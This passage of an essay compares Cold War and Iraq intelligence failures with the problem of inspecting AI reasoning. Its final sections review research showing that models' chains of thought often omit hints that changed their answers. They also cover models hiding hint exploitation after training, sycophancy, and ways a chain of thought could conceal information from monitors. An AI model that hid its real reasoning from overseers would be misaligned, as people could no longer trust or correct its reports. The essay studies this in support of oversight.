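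The other passage concerns submarines, which carried the safest American missiles. The agencies judged that the Soviets had little chance of learning to track the submarines in the open ocean within ten years. The panel noted that the Soviets had spent heavily since the 1960s on ways of detecting submarines without sound, for example from their wakes or magnetic fields. It found the absence of a working system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" that nobody had noticed.

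Garthoff objects that the panel treated a lack of evidence as ominous when it should have been reassuring, and that the threat never arose. He is right about the logic. Suppose a president thought there was a one-in-five chance that such a system existed, and an even chance that American intelligence would have spotted it if it existed. When nobody spotted one, the president's estimate should have fallen to one in nine. If the system was impossible to spot, the estimate should have stayed at one in five. The heavy spending justified a higher starting estimate, but finding nothing could not raise it.

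The rest of the passage is more defensible. The panel concluded that nobody could forecast Soviet success with any assurance, that the chance was not zero, and that neutral scientists should review the evidence. It also noted that the Navy strictly controlled much of that evidence. Foster had complained to Ford the year before that the Navy did not want its anti-submarine information to reach the intelligence agencies. Under the rules, the panels were to see all the evidence available to the A Team, but the A Team's own access was incomplete on this question.

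### The leaks and the verdicts

Details of the exercise leaked to the press, against the instructions of both Bush and Cherne. On 26 December 1976, the New York Times cited the view that Team B had reversed the official estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that this was incorrect and that nobody had established who was responsible for the leaks. The agencies wrote in the estimate that the Soviets were seeking the ability to fight and survive a nuclear war. The State Department doubted that Soviet leaders considered this a practical aim, while military intelligence believed that they considered it attainable. Garthoff thinks that Team B encouraged the military dissenters and made the CIA's wording more cautious, but changed little else.

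The earliest review is one of the more balanced. In February 1977, staff of the director of central intelligence checked the panel's charges against estimates going back to 1960. In their draft, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977), they complained that the panel's alternative view was "asserted, not documented". But they upheld the charge of mirror-imaging, because the agencies had assumed that Moscow would settle for rough equality in missiles although Soviet writings available in the 1960s pointed to a different doctrine. They did not accept the charge on every subject, finding for instance that the agencies had reached their conclusion on anti-submarine warfare by analysis. They also reported that the agencies had written little about Soviet aims because few of their readers had asked for it.

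The senators reached a similar verdict on the procedure a year later. They considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms valid, especially on technical questions, but thought the choice of members had predetermined the panel's conclusions about Soviet objectives. They also criticised the panel for spending much of its effort on old estimates when it was supposed to write alternatives to parts of the new one. They did not try to judge whose view of the Soviet Union was correct.

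Three senators on the subcommittee added separate views. Gary Hart called the experiment camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Moynihan saw nothing wrong with choosing sceptics, and remarked that a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could assess the quality of two opposing arguments without asking which was true. Wallop had a point, but in 1978 the senators had no better means of finding out which argument was true than Ford had had.

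Pipes (1986) defended the panel ten years after the exercise in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. He traced American thinking about deterrence to the scientists who built the atomic bomb and believed it had permanently changed the nature of war. He argued that the Soviets had never accepted this. In his view, they were building powerful, accurate missiles with several warheads, which they would need to attack silos but not to destroy cities.

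The Soviet records weaken his argument, because the missiles of 1976 were not accurate enough for the job. Podvig also describes a fierce internal debate that ended around the early 1970s with a decision to put missiles in hardened silos so that they could survive an attack and retaliate. A 1995 study based on interviews with former Soviet officials found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike, according to History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

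Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that the errors always overstated the danger. Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the arms control agency under Carter and later wrote a book about Team B, dismissed the panel's specific claims about weapons as fantasy. Garthoff had once worked on estimates at the CIA, which also published his essay, but much of his case consists of numbers that others can check. He is sometimes too hard on the panel. He counts a mobile missile-defence system among its failed predictions, when the panel had written only that mobile components could add up to a significant capability. His criticism is stronger on the Soviet economy. The panel saw no sign that civilian needs would restrain the military build-up, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending, and they kept that growth low for nine years.

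Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia, offers a way to reconcile some of these views. He argues that Soviet plans for fighting a war, if one came, were plainly offensive, as Pipes said, but that there was much more evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war at almost any cost. On this reading, the panel correctly identified Soviet military doctrine but mistook it for political intent. The disagreement continues more than three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. In an introduction to excerpts from the report, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing flaws that still distort American assessments.

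The board recruited auditors to correct the undercounting of the 1960s, but by the time they arrived in the mid-1970s, the official estimates were probably already too alarming. Garthoff judges that the estimates generally overstated the military threat in this period and afterwards, and the accuracy figures support him.

### How a president could choose between them

A president who received both accounts in December 1976 had few good ways to choose between them. Both sides had expertise and security clearances, so credentials didn't help. Motives didn't help either, because the agencies had a record to defend and Team B's members had built careers on warning about the Soviet Union. The agencies had made large errors in both directions, and Team B was too new to have a record. The president could have watched the two sides argue, but that would have favoured the more senior and eloquent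 speakers.

He could have asked a third group to decide, but someone would have had to choose its members too. Pipes's panel wanted experts "of indisputable neutrality" for the submarine question. It is easier to imagine neutral experts on the physics of wakes than on the aims of the Politburo. A president who asks one AI system to check another would face the same difficulty whenever the two systems disagreed.

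Satellites had settled the missile gap debate by showing how few launchers the Soviets had, but they could not show what Soviet leaders intended to do with them. The panel's numerical forecasts could be tested, but only years after Ford had left office.

Team B therefore gives the continuity argument some support. The auditors could read the estimators' reasoning and nearly all of their evidence, yet the dispute remained unresolved. Making an AI system's reasoning equally readable would not settle a disagreement of this kind either. But reading the estimates let the panel identify a specific assumption, that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did. The director's own staff could then review sixteen years of estimates, confirm that the assumption was there, and separate the cases where it had distorted the analysis from those where it had not. They could not have done this from the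 conclusions alone.

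## Why did written dissents not stop the 2002 Iraq error?

In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State and Energy Departments disputed parts of the nuclear case in the estimate itself, and they were right about the main piece of evidence. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, and teams that searched the country afterwards found that the agencies had been wrong about almost everything except Iraq's missiles.

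### A three-week estimate

Between 9 and 17 September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, four Democratic senators wrote to request a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. US intelligence agencies had never produced one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 inquiry. Estimates normally take months, but the officer in charge finished this one in about three weeks.

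Many analysts told the committee that haste had harmed the estimate's wording, though most thought they would have reached the same conclusions with more time. Haste also seems to have kept a dissent out of the estimate. A State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment that an Iraqi drone was probably for delivering germ weapons, but did not join the Air Force's written objection and blamed the speed of the process for this. The committee concluded that lack of time had caused none of the fundamental flaws. This is plausible, because the analysts took much of the text from papers they had already agreed on.

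In the estimate's opening summary, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. They thought Iraq had probably stocked 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, but admitted they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

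The summary also recorded the disagreements. The Energy Department doubted that Iraq was buying certain aluminium tubes for its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and saw no compelling case that Iraq had a coherent nuclear programme. The Air Force thought the drone was mainly for reconnaissance. But the summary recorded no objection to the claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

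President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Case Study*, published in March 2005, compared the estimate with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stocks at about the same time.

### How the caveats disappeared

The estimate's summary sounded more certain than its full text. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee that the summary, which said Baghdad "has" these weapons, would have reflected the full text more accurately if it had said "we assess that Baghdad has" them. The agencies also did not admit until page 13 that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. By then they had twice written that Iraq was rebuilding it.

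On 4 October 2002 the CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, an unclassified version of the estimate. The classified summary began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public paper began "Iraq has continued", presenting the judgment as fact, and left out the State Department's alternative view. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* later marked the missing words line by line. Nobody outside the government could make that comparison until the White House released the classified summary in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

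The president also received short daily articles on Iraq. The WMD Commission found that their headlines left no room for doubt. A series of articles on the same subject could look like mounting evidence when they all came from one source.

### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and later obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were bodies for small artillery rockets.

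The tubes could have worked in a centrifuge, but not well. The department's Oak Ridge laboratory calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make enough uranium for one weapon a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and no country secretly trying to acquire the bomb had ever run that many. CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that it had made crude aluminium centrifuges before. The commission considered this part of the dispute fairly close.

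Whether the tubes were for rockets was a much easier question. They were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in the Nasser 81, a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had circulated those dimensions in August 2001. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose rocket experts the CIA relied on, judged that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later told investigators that they had not known the Nasser's dimensions. A CIA officer had also suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied to make the Nasser, but the agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

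When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story. As with the Air Force's suspected missile sites in 1961, contrary evidence could no longer weaken the theory, in this case that the tubes were for centrifuges.

A careful reader of the estimate could have seen that the government's nuclear experts, at the Energy Department, rejected the tubes as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's dissent gave further reasons for doubt, including the very large quantity of tubes and the lack of secrecy about the purchases. But the Energy Department weakened its objection by still agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, based on other purchases and reports about African uranium. The department's own analyst later conceded to the commission that it had not wanted to say otherwise before the war.

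Senior policymakers also heard from the CIA that the agencies disagreed about the tubes and that the rocket explanation was probably false. But the policymakers didn't know that the Army's experts had never compared the tubes with the rocket.

### Curveball

In the late 1990s, the agencies wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons. By 2002 they wrote that it had them, largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. He described truck-mounted factories that made germ weapons and moved to avoid inspectors. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the human intelligence branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from him.

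German intelligence questioned Curveball and passed on the results, but would not let American officers question him, saying that he refused to speak to Americans. The Pentagon's collectors saw their job as passing on reports and left analysts to judge whether he was truthful. The analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. They found it detailed and accurate, and it fitted what they already believed.

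One American met Curveball before the war. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer working with the CIA visited him to check for signs of exposure to a germ weapon, because Curveball claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident. The result was inconclusive. The officer noticed that Curveball appeared to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.

In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it believed much of Curveball's reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures also showed a wall across the route that the trucks he described had supposedly taken. CIA analysts knew about the wall but speculated that it was a temporary structure put up to deceive them.

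Around the time the agencies finished the estimate, a German intelligence officer told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. At a heated meeting in December, a member of the division chief's staff argued against relying on Curveball, but a weapons analyst argued for him and won. The division chief said he had personally warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and its director, George Tenet, before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claim at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. McLaughlin did not remember such a warning, and Tenet denied receiving one. The WMD Commission could not fully reconcile their accounts, but it found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts about Curveball.

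Readers could not have discovered from the estimate how weak the evidence for Iraq's mobile weapons factories was. The agencies attributed it to "multiple sensitive sources" and described Curveball as a credible defector, apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible. Each of the other sources had supplied only one report. Pentagon officials had declared one of those sources a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts kept using it.

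Experts at other agencies could see little more. The CIA did not share its messages about Curveball's behaviour with analysts outside the agency, so the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had objected effectively to the tubes, lacked the information to object to him. When the Germans finally let the CIA question him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq during the accident he claimed to have witnessed.

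### What readers and checkers could have done

A State Department analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that many readers of estimates never get beyond the key judgments. Only a small group of lawmakers had access to the classified text. President Bush received a separate summary that included the State Department's view that the evidence pointed to "at most, a limited" nuclear effort. The committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) states that the White House refused to show the senators Bush's daily briefs, so they could not fully determine whether the agencies' judgments had properly reached policymakers.

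Reading the whole estimate would have helped most with the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The agencies left it out of the key judgments, and on page 84 the State Department called it "highly dubious". On 9 October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that supposedly recorded a uranium sale by Niger. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for months. In January 2003 Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government. When experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw the papers, they immediately recognised them as forgeries, and one of the papers gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday.

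Failure to read the full estimate explains only part of the error. Readers could learn of the dispute over the tubes from the summary alone, and the full text would not have helped them with Curveball.

| Check | Who could make it before the war | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the tubes with Iraq's own rocket | Any agency that had the Energy Department's 2001 paper | The Army's rocket analysts did not know the rocket's dimensions |
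| Get the specifications of the Italian original | The CIA | The CIA turned the proposal down |
| Examine the Niger papers | The CIA, from October 2002 | Its analysts waited months, and the IAEA identified the forgery |
| Count the reports behind the mobile factories | Analysts who held the reports | The agencies cited "multiple" sources |
| Question Curveball | German intelligence | The CIA got access in March 2004 |
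| Learn that Saddam had halted the programmes | Probably six or seven senior Iraqis | The CIA had no source in Iraq reporting on the weapons after 1998 |

The last entry comes from the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, which summarised the Senate findings.

Checking the rocket and the Niger papers did not require a spy in Baghdad or Germany's permission. The president could not have checked them himself, but he could have sent someone to ask the Army's analysts what they had compared the tubes with.

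### What the inquiries found

The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and reviewed over 30,000 pages. They found that most of the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted in Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The senators blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, which they called "group think" (reproduced by OnTheIssues).

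Before the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and their analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, but objected that this suspicion had hardened into a presumption, with analysts demanding proof that the weapons did not exist. In twelve years the agencies had not produced a single paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed the weapons. Even the State Department's dissenters believed that he was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear capabilities.

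An official involved in the estimate, quoted by ProCon, still maintained after the war that the agencies had reached their judgments soundly.

Both inquiries also criticised what they called layering, in which analysts build one judgment on another and forget how uncertain the first one was. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that the chemical team had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a programme. Curveball's reports of biological weapons then reversed that drift, because the team reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that Iraq has biological weapons, and 80 per cent sure that it has chemical weapons if it has biological ones. The chance that it has both is 64 per cent, but an analyst who treats the biological weapons as established will report 80 per cent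 for the chemical ones.

The estimate listed the chemical and biological judgments separately, so its readers could not tell that confidence in one had come from the other. Investigators learned this by questioning the chemical weapons analyst. Questioning had limits, though, because people remembered the warnings about Curveball differently.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had made analysts change their judgments. The Senate committee reached the same conclusion, although some of its Democratic members thought the inquiry had not gone far enough. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that the commission recommended pushing the agencies harder without establishing whether the White House had already pushed them too hard. No analyst reported an order to change a judgment, but the Energy Department's reluctance to contradict the case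 for war suggests that no order was needed.

It is still disputed whether the estimate led to the war or followed the decision to fight it. In the first half of 2002, months before the senators asked for an estimate, Bush and his senior officials indicated that they were willing to use force. Analysts told the commission that the "impending war" had made them lean towards the worst case. When the officer who had met Curveball repeated his doubts shortly before Powell's speech, a CIA official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

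The estimate may have come too late to influence the president's decision, but it may still have influenced Congress, which had not yet voted. Dianne Feinstein, one of the senators who requested it, had called it vital to any resolution on Iraq, and both houses authorised force within two weeks of receiving it. The commission had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate committee did not finish examining this until June 2008, when it found that the intelligence of the time had not supported several of the administration's claims about Iraq's weapons, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

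### Directive 203

The Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to pass an intelligence reform law in 2004, according to the National Intelligence University. The law required reviewers to evaluate the agencies' analysis, including whether it properly expressed uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put this requirement into practice in 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets nine standards for analysts' work.

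Several of the directive's requirements address what went wrong in 2002. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and the directive strongly encourages them to say which sources matter most to a judgment. They must distinguish information from assumptions, state any assumption an argument depends on, and explain what follows if it is false. They must consider plausible alternatives and explain any change in a judgment, such as the shift from "could have" to "has" on biological weapons. They must also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

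The directive assigns percentage ranges to words of probability. "Likely" and "probable" mean 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. The scale stops at 99 per cent, so a judgment stated as fact, such as "Baghdad has", does not fit it. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. But the directive never defined levels of confidence, and the National Intelligence University reports that agencies have used the term inconsistently.

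These rules would have made it harder to hide how much depended on Curveball, but they would not have persuaded the Germans to let the CIA question him. Analysts can state only the assumptions they have noticed. The directive also assumes that the author knows what a judgment is based on, and a language model may not.

### Would AI have helped?

In The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can* (April 2023), two intelligence veterans of the period argue that modern AI could have kept old information from getting lost, shown how analysts weighed their evidence, and exposed group think and layering. They also suggest that image recognition could have correctly identified a vehicle that Powell presented in his speech as a mobile laboratory.

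Their case is strongest for tracing sources. A program that linked every judgment to the reports behind it could have shown that almost all the evidence for the mobile factories came from one man. It could also have flagged the report by the known fabricator, which analysts in 2002 had to recognise from memory. Much of this needs only a well-kept database. The commission noted that the agencies had no electronic way to trace which finished papers had used which sources.

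AI would have helped less where people dismissed information, as they did with the wall, or declined to collect it, as they did with the Italian rocket. The Army's analysts said they had never received the Energy Department's paper, and software restricted to the files its user may read would have missed it too. Image recognition could not have identified the mobile factories, because they did not exist. When satellites failed to find them, analysts concluded that Iraq had hidden them well.

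A language model could also have made the problem worse. If analysts had asked one to draft the estimate from the agencies' archive, it would have worked from twelve years of papers, all written on the assumption that Iraq had kept its weapons. The analysts in 2002 assembled much of their text from such papers by hand, and a model would have done the same faster and in smoother prose.

The veterans also warn that AI answers the questions people ask but cannot ensure they are the right ones. In their view, the agencies answered "what is the evidence that Iraq has WMD?" when they should have asked how confident they were, or what they knew. The estimate's title, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, supports this view because it assumes the programmes existed. But asking about confidence would not have been enough, because the agencies did report their level of confidence,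 which was high.

Analysts could more usefully have asked what they would expect to see if Saddam had destroyed his weapons in 1991 and did not want his neighbours to know. They would have expected inspectors to find nothing and Iraqi officials to obstruct them anyway, which is what happened. AI can now plan and evaluate, which the veterans wrote it could not yet do, and a current model could list such possibilities in seconds if asked. A human analyst could have done the same in an afternoon in 2002, but the national intelligence officer for the region told the commission that it would have been very difficult to get the idea published, even as an exercise.

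## Is a human analyst's reasoning easier to inspect than an AI's?

Investigators learned much of what went wrong with the Iraq estimate by asking analysts how they had reached their judgments. People who think AI opacity is a new problem for leaders can argue that AI removes this check. Those who think the problem is an old one can reply that people often don't know why they believe something, so an analyst's account may be no more reliable than a machine's.

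### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, developed this reply for automated decisions about matters such as bail, parole and insurance. They suspected that critics ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their argument to two premises and a conclusion:

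1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, that worry is a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence of human opacity from several professions. A human credit checker is less likely to approve an unshaven loan applicant than a well-groomed one, whatever reasons the checker gives. Prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as it affects jurors, although both try hard to be impartial. A judge may also decide which outcome is fair and then look for precedents to support it.

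People accept the reasons that officials and judges give, even though they cannot inspect the brains that produced them. Such reasons rely on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and aims and ignores how the person or machine is built. "Mary stayed at home because she is saving for a house" is a good explanation, though it leaves out what happened in her brain. An algorithm's decision can be explained in a similar way, by listing the factors that counted most or the changes that would have reversed it. Someone who also demands to see the algorithm's inner workings is asking for more than any judge could supply.

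They concede that the required transparency should rise with the stakes, and give the example of an office-holder who can deploy the armed forces. They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. So their argument implies that a machine and an analyst advising a president on war should both meet a very demanding standard, and it does not excuse a president who goes to war on a machine's unexplained advice.

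### How well people know their own reasons

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes "choice blindness" experiments by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made.

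Choosing a face takes seconds and leaves no record, whereas an analyst who spends weeks studying aluminium tubes writes down dimensions and calculations. A colleague can check these without relying on anyone's self-knowledge. But the notes may not explain why the analyst found one calculation convincing and not another, or why an Iraqi explanation sounded like a cover story.

A stated reason can justify a judgment even if it did not produce that judgment. Arthur Lundahl told President Kennedy that his interpreters had recognised the Soviet missile by its length. They may have, or an experienced interpreter may have recognised it before anyone measured it. Kennedy didn't need to know, because a second interpreter could measure the object and reach the same conclusion. The same would be true if an AI system had identified the missile and cited its length.

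The real cause of an analyst's judgment matters more when nobody can independently check the stated reason. An analyst who finds a defector credible, or thinks a foreign leader is bluffing, weighs many impressions at once. To decide whether to trust that judgment, a reader needs to know which impressions were decisive, and the psychological evidence is most worrying on this point.

Intelligence agencies try to compensate by making analysts defend their reasons to one another. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that groups help as much as people think. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people tried to jump the queue for a photocopier. Asking "May I use the Xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" worked better than asking without the "because" clause, although the clause gave no real reason. They admit that this informal setting was very different from a public committee. Still, analysts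 did accept some weak reasons during coordination in 2002, including the claim that satellites could not find the mobile factories because Iraq had hidden them well.

### Should machines meet a higher standard?

Some philosophers who defend a stricter standard for machines begin with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A broken sensor sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and an automatic stability system pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This is true, but it leaves out the designers' mistake of letting the system rely so heavily on one sensor. Engineers are responsible for a machine's design and can examine and change it far more easily than anyone can examine or change a brain, so it is reasonable to ask more of them.

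The same philosophers add that some systems cannot be explained in terms of beliefs. An image classifier may recognise dogs by an arithmetical combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. A second program can translate the combination into familiar words, but nobody can tell whether the translation is accurate.

For an intelligence agency, the lesson of the crash is partly about organisations. The claim about Iraq's mobile factories depended on one man, much as the aircraft's safety depended on one sensor, and investigators established this from files and messages without needing direct access to anyone's thoughts. An AI system has comparable records, such as the documents it retrieved and the instructions the agency gave it. These records are well worth demanding, but they describe the system around the language model, not what happens inside the model.

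Peters accepts that people invent reasons for their choices, but argues that an invented reason can still become a good guide to what they do later. Giving a reason commits a person to think and act accordingly, and other people object if they don't. In follow-ups to the face experiment, participants saw the same pairs again and kept choosing the face they had defended over the one they had originally picked. In another experiment, people rated a policy statement and were then falsely told they had taken the opposite side. Many argued for the position they had supposedly taken, and the shift in views persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the new position.

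The AI explanations Peters had in mind cannot become accurate in this way, because they come from a second program that approximates the first and has no influence on it. Suppose a system predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explaining program cites age because the two are correlated. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer fixes it, whereas a human official who had cited age would feel some pressure to start using age in later decisions. Peters claimed only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, and knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

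Committing to a stated reason is useful when an analyst makes many similar judgments. An interpreter who claims to identify missiles by length has to apply the same test next time, or colleagues will notice. It helps much less with a single decision about a blockade or an invasion, because the president needs to know the basis for this judgment rather than how the analyst will approach the next one. Commitment can also entrench an error. CIA analysts who had argued for a year that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges had a strong incentive to keep thinking so.

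Language models have also blurred the contrast that Peters drew. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and generates each new fragment from the text so far, so a written reason can influence what follows. But that reason does not affect the model in a separate conversation unless someone supplies the earlier text again.

Hill grants that people may be just as opaque as machines but denies that this should reassure anyone, because one of two equally opaque decision-makers can be much more dangerous than the other. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system follows its instructions in some strange way and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would choose to do, however obscure the official's motives. Hill thinks the important question is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, and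 people have watched one another for a long time, whereas AI systems change quickly and their developers train them on different data for different goals.

Human analysts at least make familiar mistakes. They reason from precedent, assume that foreigners think like Americans (mirror-imaging), or try so hard not to repeat the last error that they make the opposite one. The CIA's reviewers could look for mirror-imaging in old estimates because they already knew about it, whereas an AI model might make errors that no reviewer has learned to look for.

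Hill is less convincing on safety, since familiar human failings produced the missile gap and the Iraq estimate. AI has some familiar failings too. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier study in which five leading AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers their users had suggested, and many intelligence officers will have seen a colleague do the same.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

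Philosophers can settle only part of this, because the rest depends on what investigators can actually find out from each kind of adviser.

| Way of finding out | Human analyst | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for reasons | The analyst may invent them, but colleagues can hold the analyst to them | The model may invent them, and they do not bind it in later conversations |
| Read the working | Notes, drafts and messages, if they survive | The chain of thought, if the developer gives access |
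| Repeat the task with one thing changed | Seldom possible, because the analyst remembers the first attempt | Easy, and repeatable thousands of times |
| Look inside | Not practical | Researchers can record the activity but struggle to interpret it |

Because a model can easily be given the same task again, researchers have been able to test whether its chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The face experiment was similar in that the experimenter also knew something that an accurate account would have included.

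In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the study on which this work is modelled. By Young's account, its researchers gave models six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so greater length did not indicate a more faithful account. When the researchers rewarded the models in training for exploiting hints, the models learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

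Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than size did. The hints closest to an analyst's temptation to please a minister were those that played on the user's opinion, and models acknowledged these in 53.9 per cent of cases, less often than most other hints.

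These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also vary greatly with the type of hint. Young describes a separate study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it omits a hint, and that just searching for the relevant words can mislead. Analysts' drafts are selective too. An analyst might look harder at the rocket theory because a respected colleague favours it, find good technical grounds for it, and write down only those grounds. They would be genuine, but if three other agencies had been listening to the same colleague, a reader would want to know.

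Someone who sees only a model's answer learns less about what influenced it than someone who can also read the chain of thought. A keyword search of Young's data found that 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap further. Counting keywords is a crude method, but the difference is large. A specialist who reads the thinking on the president's behalf would often learn of an influence that a president who sees only the answer would usually miss.

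That specialist would need the original text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activity, its raw chain of thought, a summary of that text, and the explanation it gives the user. They warn that a developer's summary may remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The Iraq estimate lost its caveats in a similar way.

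### How readable the newest models are

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a chain of thought can mislead. First, a model may settle on an answer and then write a justification, which researchers can detect by planting a hint. Second, a model may need to generate the text to complete its calculation, even though the words do not describe that calculation. Researchers test for this by deleting or altering passages and checking whether the answer gets worse. Third, a model may conceal information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the text should make the model perform worse. No single test catches all three problems. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none of them had reported a full set of tests.

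Multiple-choice questions may make models' written reasoning look less faithful than it is on harder work. A model can often answer such a question without writing out any steps, so the text contributes little to the answer. When a model can solve a problem only by working through the steps in writing, the text shows more of its reasoning.

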